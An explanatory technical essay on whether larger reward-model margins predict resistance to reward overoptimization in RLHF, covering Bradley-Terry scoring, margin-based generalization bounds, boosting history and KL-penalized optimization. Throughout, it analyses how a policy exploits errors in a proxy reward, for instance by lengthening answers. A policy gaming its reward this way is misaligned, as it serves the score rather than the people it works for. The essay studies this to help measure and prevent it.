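# Do larger reward margins predict resistance to reward overoptimization?

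## What are reward margins and reward overoptimization?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, which should be higher for responses people would like more. Developers train it on comparisons from human or AI judges, then use its scores to improve a language model, called the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A reward margin is the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, usually the score of the response a judge preferred minus that of the one the judge rejected. Reward overoptimization happens when the policy's scores keep rising while its responses get worse.

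Margins are easy to compute from a few thousand held-out comparisons. Measuring how well a reward model resists overoptimization takes a full optimization run and an independent way of judging the results. A link between margins and this resistance would therefore help people choose between reward models.

### From comparisons to scores

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), shows the usual procedure. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and the team trained the reward model on all of them. The reward model was a six-billion-parameter language model whose output layer the team had replaced with one that produces a number.

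A ranking contains no scores, so something has to turn comparisons into numbers. That is the job of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives its usual form in two steps. Suppose that every response has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge picks A over B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Now write each strength as the exponential of a score r. After a little cancelling, the probability becomes

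P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−m), where m = r(A) − r(B).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the margin m, so nothing else about the scores affects the prediction. Adding 100 to every score changes no predictions, which is why the InstructGPT team could shift its reward model's scores after training so that human-written responses averaged zero.

Training adjusts the network to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the logistic function of the margin m, or log(1 + e^−m). *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. It cautions that the model is an approximation that often works, rather than a claim that human values are literally a single number.

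| Margin in favor of A | Predicted share preferring A | Loss if the judge chose A | Loss if the judge chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.01 | 5.01 |

A margin of 1 means the odds are about 2.7 to 1 that a judge will pick A, and each further unit multiplies the odds by the same factor. Statisticians call this scale log-odds.

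### How large a margin should be

A margin is a prediction of how often people will prefer one response to another, so it can be too large. If 73 people in 100 prefer response A, the margin that matches them is the logarithm of 73/27, or about 1, and the average loss over the hundred people is about 0.58. Raising the margin to 3 reduces the loss for the 73 but increases it much more for the other 27. The average rises to 0.86, which is worse than the 0.69 a reward model would get by giving both responses the same score. With enough labels per pair, training should therefore stop at a finite margin wherever people disagree. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this in terms of win rates, with the reward model's predicted probabilities moving until they match the rates at which people chose each response.

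The InstructGPT paper reports that its labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. This is the chance that two labelers make the same choice on a pair, which is lower than the share of labelers who choose the more popular response. If every pair split the labelers in the same proportion, that share would be about 84%, and the correct margin would be near 1.6.

In practice many datasets hold a single label per pair, often a majority vote. The loss for one label has no lowest point; it goes on shrinking as the margin grows. What holds the margin back is that the network has to fit many similar pairs with conflicting labels at once, and that developers usually stop after one pass through the data. The brake does not always hold. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes predicted probabilities drifting toward 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry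 reward models. (It calls this over-optimization, but the fault lies in fitting the reward model, before anyone has optimized a policy against it.)

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence that reward margins are too large on pairs that annotators disagree about. It examines the individual annotations behind two preference datasets. Among pairs on which at least one annotator had a strong preference, annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Most of the disagreements examined came from taste, such as how long an answer should be, or from vague prompts, and few looked like mistakes. Reward models mostly failed to reflect this disagreement. When no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, one large public reward model gave an average probability of 0.84 to whichever response it scored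 higher. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, where the right figure is 0.5, it still gave 0.76. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote lowered the probabilities, but the reward models still gave contested pairs margins similar to those of settled pairs.

A large gap can also favor the worse response. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) includes a test pair in which one response admits to not knowing the answer and the other explains the American electoral college with subtle errors. Anthropic's reward models strongly favored the response with the errors. The researchers had written that response, and the reward models had trained only on text from language models, so the response was probably unlike anything in the training data.

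### Several quantities called "margin"

The raw margin is the difference described so far, measured in the reward model's own units. It is a weak measure of quality because it depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes every score and raw margin ten times larger, and the model's predictions more confident, without changing how it ranks responses.

A normalized margin removes this effect by dividing the raw margin by a measure of scale, such as the norm of the network's weights (roughly, their overall size) or the spread of its scores. But the result is no longer a log-odds, so researchers cannot check it against human agreement rates. Results can also depend on which measure of scale a researcher picks.

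Both of these usually describe a fixed set of comparisons that someone has already judged. An on-policy margin is the score gap between two responses sampled from the policy during its training. No judge has compared these responses, so there is no label showing which should score higher. The size of the gap shows how sharply the reward model separates the responses that optimization is choosing among.

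A margin label, by contrast, is an annotator's rating of how much better one response is than another. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second generation of language models, describes collecting these ratings on a four-point scale and using them in the reward model's loss. The reward model then had to put a wider gap between the scores of responses that annotators found clearly different. Meta dropped this margin term in the next generation, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the improvements from it diminished as the data grew.

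### Optimizing against a proxy

The proxy reward is the score that a policy is trained to raise. What people actually want is harder to measure, so experiments use a stand-in called the gold reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the setup that most later work copies. A large reward model stands in for human judges and labels pairs of responses, and smaller reward models learn from those labels. The researchers then optimize against a small model and track the large model's score. This is much cheaper than asking people at every step, but it leaves out any mismatch between what judges choose and what they actually want.

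In that design, the large model always labeled the response with the higher gold score as better, however slight the difference. The labels therefore contained no disagreement, and nothing in the data trained the small models to produce modest margins. Gao and colleagues rescaled the scores afterwards to correct for this. Without such a correction, raw margins from these experiments do not predict human preferences.

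The simplest way to optimize a proxy reward is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing any weights. *Llama 2* plots scores for up to 100 samples per prompt. As expected, the best score rises with n while the median stays the same.

Researchers quantify the optimization pressure at a given n with KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the old one. It is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A policy that produced only the better half of its former responses, in their old proportions, would have moved by log 2, or 0.69 nats. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 0.6 nats for the best of 4 and 5.9 for the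 best of 1,000, so each further nat requires far more samples than the last. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) treats the formula as an upper limit and notes that all reward models therefore face the same optimization pressure at the same n.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Most developers subtract a penalty from the score to keep the policy from changing too much. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The scale of the reward matters here because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The Llama 2 team shifted its scores and rescaled them to a standard spread before this stage, partly to keep them in balance with the penalty.

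Under either method, the proxy reward typically climbs throughout. The gold reward climbs with it at first, since the reward model scores most ordinary responses correctly, then levels off, peaks and declines. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate why this happens. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns that longer is better, and optimization keeps lengthening the answers even after that stops improving them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines overoptimization as the declining part of the gold reward curve, where raising the proxy reward lowers the true one.

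Overoptimization differs from overfitting, as Lambert explains. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but that reward measures the intended goal imperfectly.

An imperfect proxy does not always produce the hump. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the rankings, so picking the best of n responses does no harm at any n. Whether the hump appears depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the responses that optimization finds.

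### Resistance, and the hypothesis

A reward model is more resistant to overoptimization if the gold reward peaks after more optimization and the gap between proxy and gold gains stays smaller along the way. The height of the peak also matters. A reward model that gave every response the same score would never show a gap or a decline, but it would be useless because the gold reward would never rise.

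*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the gap between the proxy and gold reward curves as the degree of overoptimization. The gap is a reasonable measure of how far the proxy overstates progress, and a wide gap is a warning, but it doesn't mean the gold reward has started to fall. For example, suppose a proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. By a formula that Gao and colleagues derive, the gold reward then rises half as much as the proxy, so the gap widens without limit even though the gold reward never falls.

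Resistance can also be compared only within one optimization method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same point, so a peak at 10 nats under one method is not comparable to a peak at 10 nats under the other.

The hypothesis is that, among comparable reward models, those with larger margins on held-out comparisons are more resistant to overoptimization, meaning that gold reward peaks later and higher and their scores overstate progress less. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) make a similar argument in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*. They expect training with margins to make a reward model more robust and less likely to be fooled by misleading responses with nearly equal scores.

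If a good response outscores a bad one by 0.2, errors of just over 0.1 on each, in opposite directions, can reverse their order. If the margin is 3, the errors have to exceed 1.5 each. That makes a reversal harder, provided that the larger margin did not come from stretching the whole scale, errors included. A policy under optimization is in effect searching for bad responses with inflated scores, and a clear separation between good and bad should make them harder to find.

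## What does margin theory prove about a reward model on familiar data?

Margin theory is about classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Roughly, it proves that a classifier that gets its training examples right by a wide margin will also get most new examples right, as long as they come from the same source as the training examples. A reward model acts as a classifier whenever someone uses it to pick the better of two responses, so these results apply to it. However, they come with conditions that determine which margins are worth comparing.

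The margin began as a geometric idea. The simplest classifier represents each input as a point x, a list of numbers, and divides the points with a flat boundary. It has a list of weights w and predicts one category if the weighted sum w·x is positive and the other if it is negative. When w has length 1, the size of this sum is the point's distance from the boundary, and its sign shows which side the point is on. Multiplying the sum by the correct label y, which is +1 or −1, gives the margin. The margin is positive if the classifier is right and negative if it is wrong, and its size grows with the point's distance from the boundary.

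The perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s, looks for any boundary that separates the two categories. It goes through the examples one at a time and adjusts the weights after each mistake. In 1962 Albert Novikoff proved that if some boundary through the origin separates the examples with a margin of at least γ, and no example lies farther than R from the origin, the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 100 mistakes, regardless of how many coordinates each example has.

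Support vector machines, which Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik introduced in 1995, choose the separating boundary with the largest minimum margin. They worked well on data with very many coordinates, which older theory could not explain. Mohri notes in the lecture slides *Support Vector Machines* that the older guarantee depends on the number of coordinates and becomes uninformative when that number is large. For 90,000 examples with 4,096 coordinates each, it allows the error on new data to exceed the training error by about 0.61, which is more than the 0.5 error of random guessing. A guarantee based on margins does not depend on the number of coordinates.

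### The boosting puzzle

Margins became famous because of boosting, which combines many mediocre classifiers into one good one. The best-known version, AdaBoost, trains a simple classifier, such as a decision tree, gives more weight to the examples it got wrong, trains another classifier on the reweighted data, and repeats. The final prediction is a weighted vote of all the classifiers. Each round makes the combined classifier bigger, so researchers generally expected it to eventually memorize its training data and do worse on new data.

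*Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) describes a letter-recognition experiment in which test error kept falling after training error reached zero. A single decision tree had a test error of 13.8%. AdaBoost classified every training example correctly after five trees, with a test error of 8.4%. By the thousandth tree, the combined classifier had more than two million nodes and its test error had fallen to 3.1%. Training error was zero throughout those last 995 rounds, so it cannot explain the drop from 8.4% to 3.1%.

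The trees' weighted vote had changed. An example's margin is the total weight of the trees that voted for the right label minus the largest total for any wrong label, with the weights scaled to add up to 1. It ranges from −1 to 1. After five rounds, about 7.7% of the training examples had margins below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did. AdaBoost kept focusing on the examples it had only narrowly classified correctly, and the test error fell as the margins rose.

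Schapire and colleagues also proved that this should help. Their theorem limits the error on new data by the share of training examples with margins below a threshold θ, plus a term that shrinks as θ and the number of examples grow. This bound does not depend on the number of trees. The proof replaces the full vote with a smaller one, such as an equal vote among 200 trees drawn at random, with each tree's chance of selection equal to its weight. If the full vote has a margin of at least 0.5 on an example, the chance that the small vote's margin differs from it by more than 0.25 is below 0.4%. So a vote with wide margins behaves almost like a vote of 200 trees, however many trees it contains. There are far fewer possible votes of 200 trees, and a classifier from a smaller set is less likely to fit the training data by luck. The team acknowledged that its bounds were too loose for practical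 numerical predictions, and offered them as an explanation of the shape of the curves.

### Breiman's challenge

In *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, Breiman (1999) compared AdaBoost with arc-gv, a variant that pushes the smallest margin on any training example toward the largest value possible. Arc-gv produced wider margins than AdaBoost across the whole training set but did worse on test data in almost every case. If wide margins explained why boosting works, arc-gv should have done better, so Breiman concluded that the margin explanation was incomplete.

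Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment and got the same result, but they also found that arc-gv's trees were deeper, even though Breiman had tried to keep the comparison fair by giving every tree 16 leaves. A deep tree bases some of its predictions on long chains of tests, which makes it easier to fit chance patterns in the training data. The gap between training and test error for individual trees was larger for arc-gv on all five datasets. The 1998 theorem includes a term for the complexity of the base classifiers, and arc-gv had obtained its margins partly by increasing that term.

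To remove the difference in complexity, Reyzin and Schapire ran both algorithms with decision stumps, which are all equally complex because each is a tree that makes a single test.

| Dataset | Test error with 16-leaf trees, arc-gv / AdaBoost | Tree depth, arc-gv / AdaBoost | Test error with stumps, arc-gv / AdaBoost | Average margin with stumps, arc-gv / AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 3.04% / 2.46% | 9.71 / 7.86 | 4.15% / 4.29% | 0.07 / 0.27 |
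| Ionosphere | 7.69% / 3.46% | 8.89 / 7.23 | 10.27% / 9.58% | 0.09 / 0.20 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.76% / 0.96% | 7.47 / 7.41 | 1.12% / 1.10% | 0.14 / 0.36 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.38% / 2.04% | 7.39 / 6.70 | 6.38% / 6.28% | 0.05 / 0.20 |
| Splice | 3.45% / 3.18% | 7.12 / 6.67 | 7.22% / 6.79% | 0.06 / 0.21 |

With stumps, arc-gv could no longer raise all the margins at once. Its minimum margin was usually higher than AdaBoost's, but its average margin was far lower. AdaBoost did better on four of the five datasets, though most of the differences were small. This fits the theorem, which depends on how many examples have small margins and not only on the smallest margin. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues (2011) later proved a sharper bound that also suggests the minimum margin may not be crucial.

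I think the reply rescues the theorem but weakens the simple advice to prefer larger margins. Reyzin and Schapire agreed with Breiman that maximizing margins is not enough. They also never found a case in which arc-gv had higher margins overall with base classifiers of equal complexity, which would have been the cleanest test. *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting* (2020) argues that margins do not explain enough about a newer family of boosting methods either. The dispute is a reason for caution when comparing margins between reward models of different sizes or architectures, because the larger margins may come from a more flexible model that has fitted its training data more closely.

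### The standard bound

Most modern margin bounds have the same form. Take a set of m training examples, drawn independently from one source, and choose a threshold ρ and a small probability δ in advance. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class under study satisfies

error on new data ≤ (share of training examples with margin below ρ) + (2/ρ) × (Rademacher complexity) + √(log(1/δ) / 2m).

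The first term is the training error, counting a correct answer as an error if its margin is below ρ. This term grows as ρ increases.

Rademacher complexity, in the second term, measures how well a class of scoring functions can fit random labels. It is computed by replacing each training label with a random +1 or −1 and finding the function in the class with the highest average, over the examples, of label times score. The Rademacher complexity is the average of that highest value over many random draws of the labels. A class that can fit any random labels would also fit the real ones whether or not it had learned anything, so its training results are little evidence of how it will perform on new data.

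Suppose a linear classifier's weights have length at most Λ and its inputs have length at most R. The weights match the coin flips best when they point in the direction of the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its random sign. This sum is a random walk of m steps, which ends about R√m from its starting point. Multiplying by Λ and dividing by m to get an average gives a complexity of at most RΛ/√m, a bound that does not include the number of coordinates.

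The factor 1/ρ comes from the loss used in the proof, which is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a margin of ρ or more, and linear in between. When ρ is small, the slope is steep, so a slight change in the classifier can change the loss a lot, and the loss becomes easier to fit to noise. A larger ρ makes the slope gentler and the second term smaller. Wide margins help a classifier because they allow a large ρ without raising the first term.

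The third term covers the chance of an unrepresentative training set. With δ = 0.05 and 90,000 examples it is only 0.004.

*Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) proves an error bound for linear classifiers that matches a known lower limit up to a constant factor. No guarantee based on margins and sample size can therefore improve on it by more than a constant factor for all data. The bound holds for every margin threshold at once, not just one chosen in advance. When every training example has a margin of at least ρ, the excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(ρ²m), much faster than the 1/(ρ√m) of the standard bound. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) proves a similarly tight bound for weighted votes like AdaBoost's.

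### From single examples to preference pairs

The bound needs one more step because a reward model scores responses rather than labeling each one good or bad. Suppose the model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Then the difference between two scores is the same weighted sum applied to the difference between the two embeddings. Each preference pair becomes one example whose input is the first embedding minus the second. Its label is +1 if the judge chose the first response and −1 if the judge chose the second, and its margin is the reward margin. Mohri notes in *Ranking*, another set of slides, that training a support vector machine on preferences is ordinary support vector training on these differences.

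Mohri also gives a bound that does not require the score to be linear. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m pairs,

share of new pairs ranked wrongly ≤ (share of training pairs with margin below ρ) + (2/ρ) × (C₁ + C₂) + √(log(1/δ) / 2m).

C₁ and C₂ are the Rademacher complexities of the scoring functions on the first and second members of the pairs. There are two because the reward model can fit noise in each of a pair's two responses. In *Margin-based Ranking and an Equivalence between AdaBoost and RankBoost*, Rudin and Schapire (2010) derived a bound using covering numbers, which count how many functions it takes to approximate a whole class. Their bound also suggests that algorithms that maximize the ranking margin will generalize well.

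A pair is "ranked wrongly" when the reward model disagrees with the judge, so some errors are unavoidable if judges disagree with each other. The InstructGPT labelers' agreement rate was consistent with about 16% of labels going against the majority view. A reward model that always sided with the majority would give all of those pairs a negative margin, so its first term could not fall below about 0.16. A flexible enough network could memorize the minority labels and lower the first term, but it would need larger weights, which would raise the second term.

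### A worked example

For example, a linear reward model with weights of length 1 and embeddings of length at most 1 has margins between −2 and 2. If it is trained on 90,000 independent pairs, C₁ and C₂ are each at most 1/√90,000, or 1/300. The second term is then at most (2/ρ) × (2/300), which is about 0.027 at ρ = 0.5. The third term adds 0.004 at δ = 0.05, for a total excess of about 0.031. If 20% of training pairs had margins below 0.5, the reward model would disagree with the judge on at most 23.1% of new pairs, with 95% confidence.

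At ρ = 0.05 the excess is about 0.27. A reward model gets almost no useful guarantee if most of its training pairs have margins between 0.05 and 0.5, even when it ranks every pair correctly.

These figures assume that the pairs are independent, which is rarely true of preference data. Mohri distinguishes between drawing pairs independently and drawing items and then pairing them. Pairing m items gives on the order of m² pairs, but those pairs depend on one another. InstructGPT's rankings, with up to 36 pairs per prompt, had this structure. If a judge misread the prompt, all the labels from that ranking may be wrong.

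A cautious approach is to treat each prompt as a single example whose loss is the average over its 36 pairs. The argument for the bound still works, but m is now the number of prompts, which is 2,500 for 90,000 pairs.

| Threshold ρ | Excess with 90,000 independent pairs | Excess with 2,500 prompts of 36 pairs each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.071 | 0.42 |
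| 0.05 | 0.27 | over 1 |

The truth probably lies between the two columns, since 36 pairs from one prompt carry more information than one pair. The dependence between pairs also affects training. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. The team then kept all the pairs from each prompt in the same training batch.

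### Doubling every score

Doubling the weights of the reward model in the example doubles every score and every raw margin. The training pairs that had margins above 0.5 now have margins above 1, so the first term at ρ = 1 equals its earlier value at ρ = 0.5. The weights now have length 2, so C₁ and C₂ are twice as large. The second term becomes (2/1) × (4/300), which is again 0.027, so the guarantee does not change.

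Someone who compared the two reward models by their raw margins would think the second was twice as good. The bound depends on ρ/(RΛ), which is a normalized margin: the raw margin divided by the length of the weights and the length of the embeddings. A network that increases its margins by making its embeddings longer gains nothing either. (Rescaling does still matter when a developer trains a policy with a fixed KL penalty.)

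These theorems therefore do not support the simplest version of the hypothesis, that reward models with larger raw margins generalize better, unless the models being compared have weights and embeddings of similar size.

A simpler way to find out how a reward model does on familiar data is to test it. With 5,000 held-out pairs drawn independently from the same source, the measured error is at most 1.7 percentage points too low, with 95% confidence, whatever the margins are. That is tighter than any figure in the table above, so even when a margin bound applies, it rarely adds much to a held-out accuracy score. To be useful for choosing between reward models, margins have to provide information that accuracy does not.

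### Margins in deep networks

The worked example treats the embeddings as fixed. Developers usually train the whole network, so the embeddings also adapt to the training labels, and a bound for linear classifiers no longer applies.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a version for networks with many layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the spectral norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch any input. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers together gives a limit on how much the network can magnify a small change in its input. The theorem uses this product in place of the single weight length Λ. It also includes a correction for how far the weights of each layer have moved from a reference point, such as their values before training. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the second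 term becomes

(input length) × (product of spectral norms) × (correction) / (ρ√m).

As in the linear case, scaling up the weights does not change the ratio of the margin to the product of spectral norms. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles the scores, and therefore the margins, but it also doubles that product. The same margin gives a stronger guarantee when the product is smaller, meaning that the network magnifies less.

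The three researchers trained the same image classifier twice, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. The network could fit even the random labels perfectly, so training error could not distinguish the two trained networks. However, the normalized margins were clearly smaller for the random labels than for the correct ones.

The bound is far too loose to serve as a numerical guarantee, though. If each of 20 layers can stretch some input by a factor of 1.5, the product of those factors is more than 3,300. The theorem also assumes layers that multiply by a fixed matrix and then apply a fixed function. Language models have attention layers, which multiply activations by one another, so the theorem does not directly apply to most reward models. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found a more basic problem.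 In their experiments, bounds of this kind grew with the training set, while the test error fell.

A quantity can predict well even if the theorem behind it is loose. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, tested this on hundreds of image classifiers that differed in settings such as width and regularization. They estimated each training example's distance from the decision boundary by dividing the gap between the top two scores by how quickly that gap changes with a layer's input. They did this at several layers, divided each distance by the spread of that layer's activations, and summarized the resulting margins with statistics such as quartiles. A regression on these statistics predicted the gap between training and test accuracy very well. Using margins from several layers worked better than using margins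 from one, and the method predicted the gap better than the spectrally normalized margins of 2017.

Larger comparisons were less encouraging. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and tested over 40 predictors of generalization drawn from theory. Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and for some, networks that scored worse on the measure did better on new data. The best measures were based on how much random disturbance the weights could take before training performance suffered. Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, then tested whether any measure worked in every setting they tried, rather than just on average. For every measure, they found some change to the training setup for which it consistently predicted the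 wrong direction.

Differences in method help reconcile these results. The regression in the first study learned from trained networks how much weight to give each margin statistic, then made predictions about similar networks. The later studies mostly tested fixed formulas over a wider range of changes. Margins seem to help predict test error, but how to interpret them depends on the family of networks. This suggests calibrating any margin statistic on reward models of the same kind before relying on it, though that is an extrapolation because all of these experiments used image classifiers.

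### Do the margins themselves become accurate?

Margin bounds concern which of two responses the reward model scores higher, not whether the size of the margin is correct. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the size is correct to the extent that the learned margin is close to the true log-odds that a judge prefers one response to the other.

The Bradley-Terry model was originally used to rank a fixed set of players. It has long been known that, with enough matches, the estimated scores approach the true ones, up to an additive constant. For N players, this takes at least on the order of N log N random matches. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares this with two uses in AI. A public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models had more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. In a typical dataset for reward models,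 each response appears in just one comparison, so N responses have only N/2 comparisons between them, far too few to estimate a separate score for each response.

Reward modeling is possible because similar responses have similar embeddings, so the network can learn about one response from comparisons of others. Sun and colleagues proved a convergence theorem for this case. They assume that each response has a true reward that is a sufficiently smooth function of a known and fixed embedding, and that differences between annotators follow the logistic distribution behind the Bradley-Terry model. Under these assumptions, if training gets close enough to the best possible fit, the predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The reward margins then approach the true margins as well.

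However, the guaranteed convergence is slow. The main factor in the bound shrinks like n raised to the power −s/(s + d), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of coordinates in the embedding, and s reflects how smooth and well-behaved the true reward is. With s = 4 and d = 4,096, doubling the data reduces this factor by less than 0.1%. The bound also includes a factor of log² n, which grows by about 12% when n goes from 90,000 to 180,000. So for embeddings of that size, the theorem guarantees nothing at any realistic amount of data. Actual reward models presumably do better because responses vary in far fewer ways than the embedding has coordinates, but the theorem does not use this.

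The theorem implies that a small error in probability produces a larger error in the margin when the margin is large. To convert the error from probabilities to margins, Sun and colleagues divide it by p(1 − p), where p is a preference probability. When two responses are evenly matched, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so a small error is multiplied by four. The multiplier is about 22 at a margin of 3 and about 150 at a margin of 5. Suppose a reward model's probability is too high by half a percentage point. The learned margin will be 0.02 if the true margin is 0, and about 6.4 if the true margin is 5. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should be between responses whose rewards are fairly close.

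Accurate reward scores guarantee accurate preference probabilities. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the logistic function's slope never exceeds 1/4, so an error in the margin produces an error at most a quarter as large in the probability. The reverse inference is less safe, because accurate probabilities leave wide margins poorly determined.

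The exact size of a margin may not matter. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, since best-of-n sampling picks the same response whatever the distances between scores. They prove that a reward model that agrees closely enough with the annotators will also mostly agree with the true order. One version of the theorem guarantees that about 75% of pairs are in the right order, but only if the reward model matches 99.75% of the annotators' labels and the annotators are right at least 97% of the time on nearly all pairs. Human labels on open-ended responses are much less reliable than that.

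Annotators are more reliable when the true reward gap between two responses is wide. Sun and colleagues analyze a simple model of this in which true rewards follow a bell curve. Annotators label about 67% of random pairs correctly when the rewards have a variance of 1, and about 84% when the variance is 10. Labels on pairs with wide gaps are therefore the most reliable guide to which response is better, but they give the least information about the size of the gap. At a true margin of 5, about one judge in 150 would choose the worse response, and at a margin of 7, about one in 1,100. With a single label per pair, a reward model would need hundreds of similar pairs to distinguish the two margins.

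## Why does the guarantee weaken when a policy is optimized?

Margin bounds apply to new response pairs from the same distribution as the training pairs, and optimizing the policy changes that distribution. The policy produces more responses that the reward model scores highly, including some scored highly only by error. These responses can be so rare at first that they barely affect accuracy or the average margin on held-out pairs, but later make up much of the policy's output.

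The scale of the margins also affects how far a policy moves in the first place.

### Larger scores weaken the penalty

Best-of-n sampling makes the same choices when every score is multiplied by ten. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, give this as a reason to judge a reward model by the share of pairs it ranks wrongly. Squared error, by contrast, depends on the scale of the scores.

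In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, however, doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient β. More generally, maximizing c × (average reward) − β × KL gives the same policy as maximizing (average reward) − (β/c) × KL.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) states that under the best policy, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is its score. The odds between two responses to the same prompt therefore change by a factor of e^(m/β), where m is the raw margin. With β = 0.5, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7, and a margin of 2 by about 55.

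*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an exact expression for how much reward the best policy gains. When rewards follow a normal distribution, the gain is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. If the standard deviation of the scores is s, the average score rises by s²/β at a KL divergence of s²/(2β²) nats. In a hypothetical example with s = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain is 2 at 2 nats. Doubling every score raises the KL divergence to 8 nats and the gain to 4 in the original units. If the gold reward peaked at 5 nats, the policy would stop short of the peak with the original reward model and go past it with the doubled one, even though the two models rank every response identically.

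Larger raw margins can therefore cause overoptimization sooner at a fixed β, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. But this doesn't reflect the quality of the reward model, since a plot of gold reward against KL divergence would show the same curve for both versions. The effect may also disappear without a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without one and expected rescaling to make little difference, because their training algorithm adjusts for the overall size of the loss. A fair comparison of reward models should put their scores on a common scale or compare policies at equal KL divergence.

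### Rare mistakes become common

Suppose a reward model badly overrates a fraction ε of the initial policy's responses and scores the rest correctly. Best-of-n can return an overrated response only if it draws one, and the probability of drawing at least one in n samples is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001, this probability is 1% at n = 10, 9.5% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000.

A looser limit holds for any policy, however the developer trained it. It follows from the definition of KL divergence in a few lines. Sort all responses into two groups, overrated and not. Ignoring every other difference between two policies can only lower the divergence between them. So if the optimized policy gives the overrated group a total probability p, then

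KL ≥ p log(p/ε) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

The terms p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) never add up to less than −log 2, and −(1 − p) log(1 − ε) is never negative. Replacing them with these minimum values and rearranging gives

p ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/ε).

The table applies both limits to ε = 0.001. The KL column uses the standard formula for best-of-n, which Beirami and colleagues proved is an upper limit on the true divergence.

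| n | KL divergence (nats) | Highest chance of an overrated response, best-of-n | Highest chance, any policy with this KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4% | 19% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.0% | 30% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 96% |

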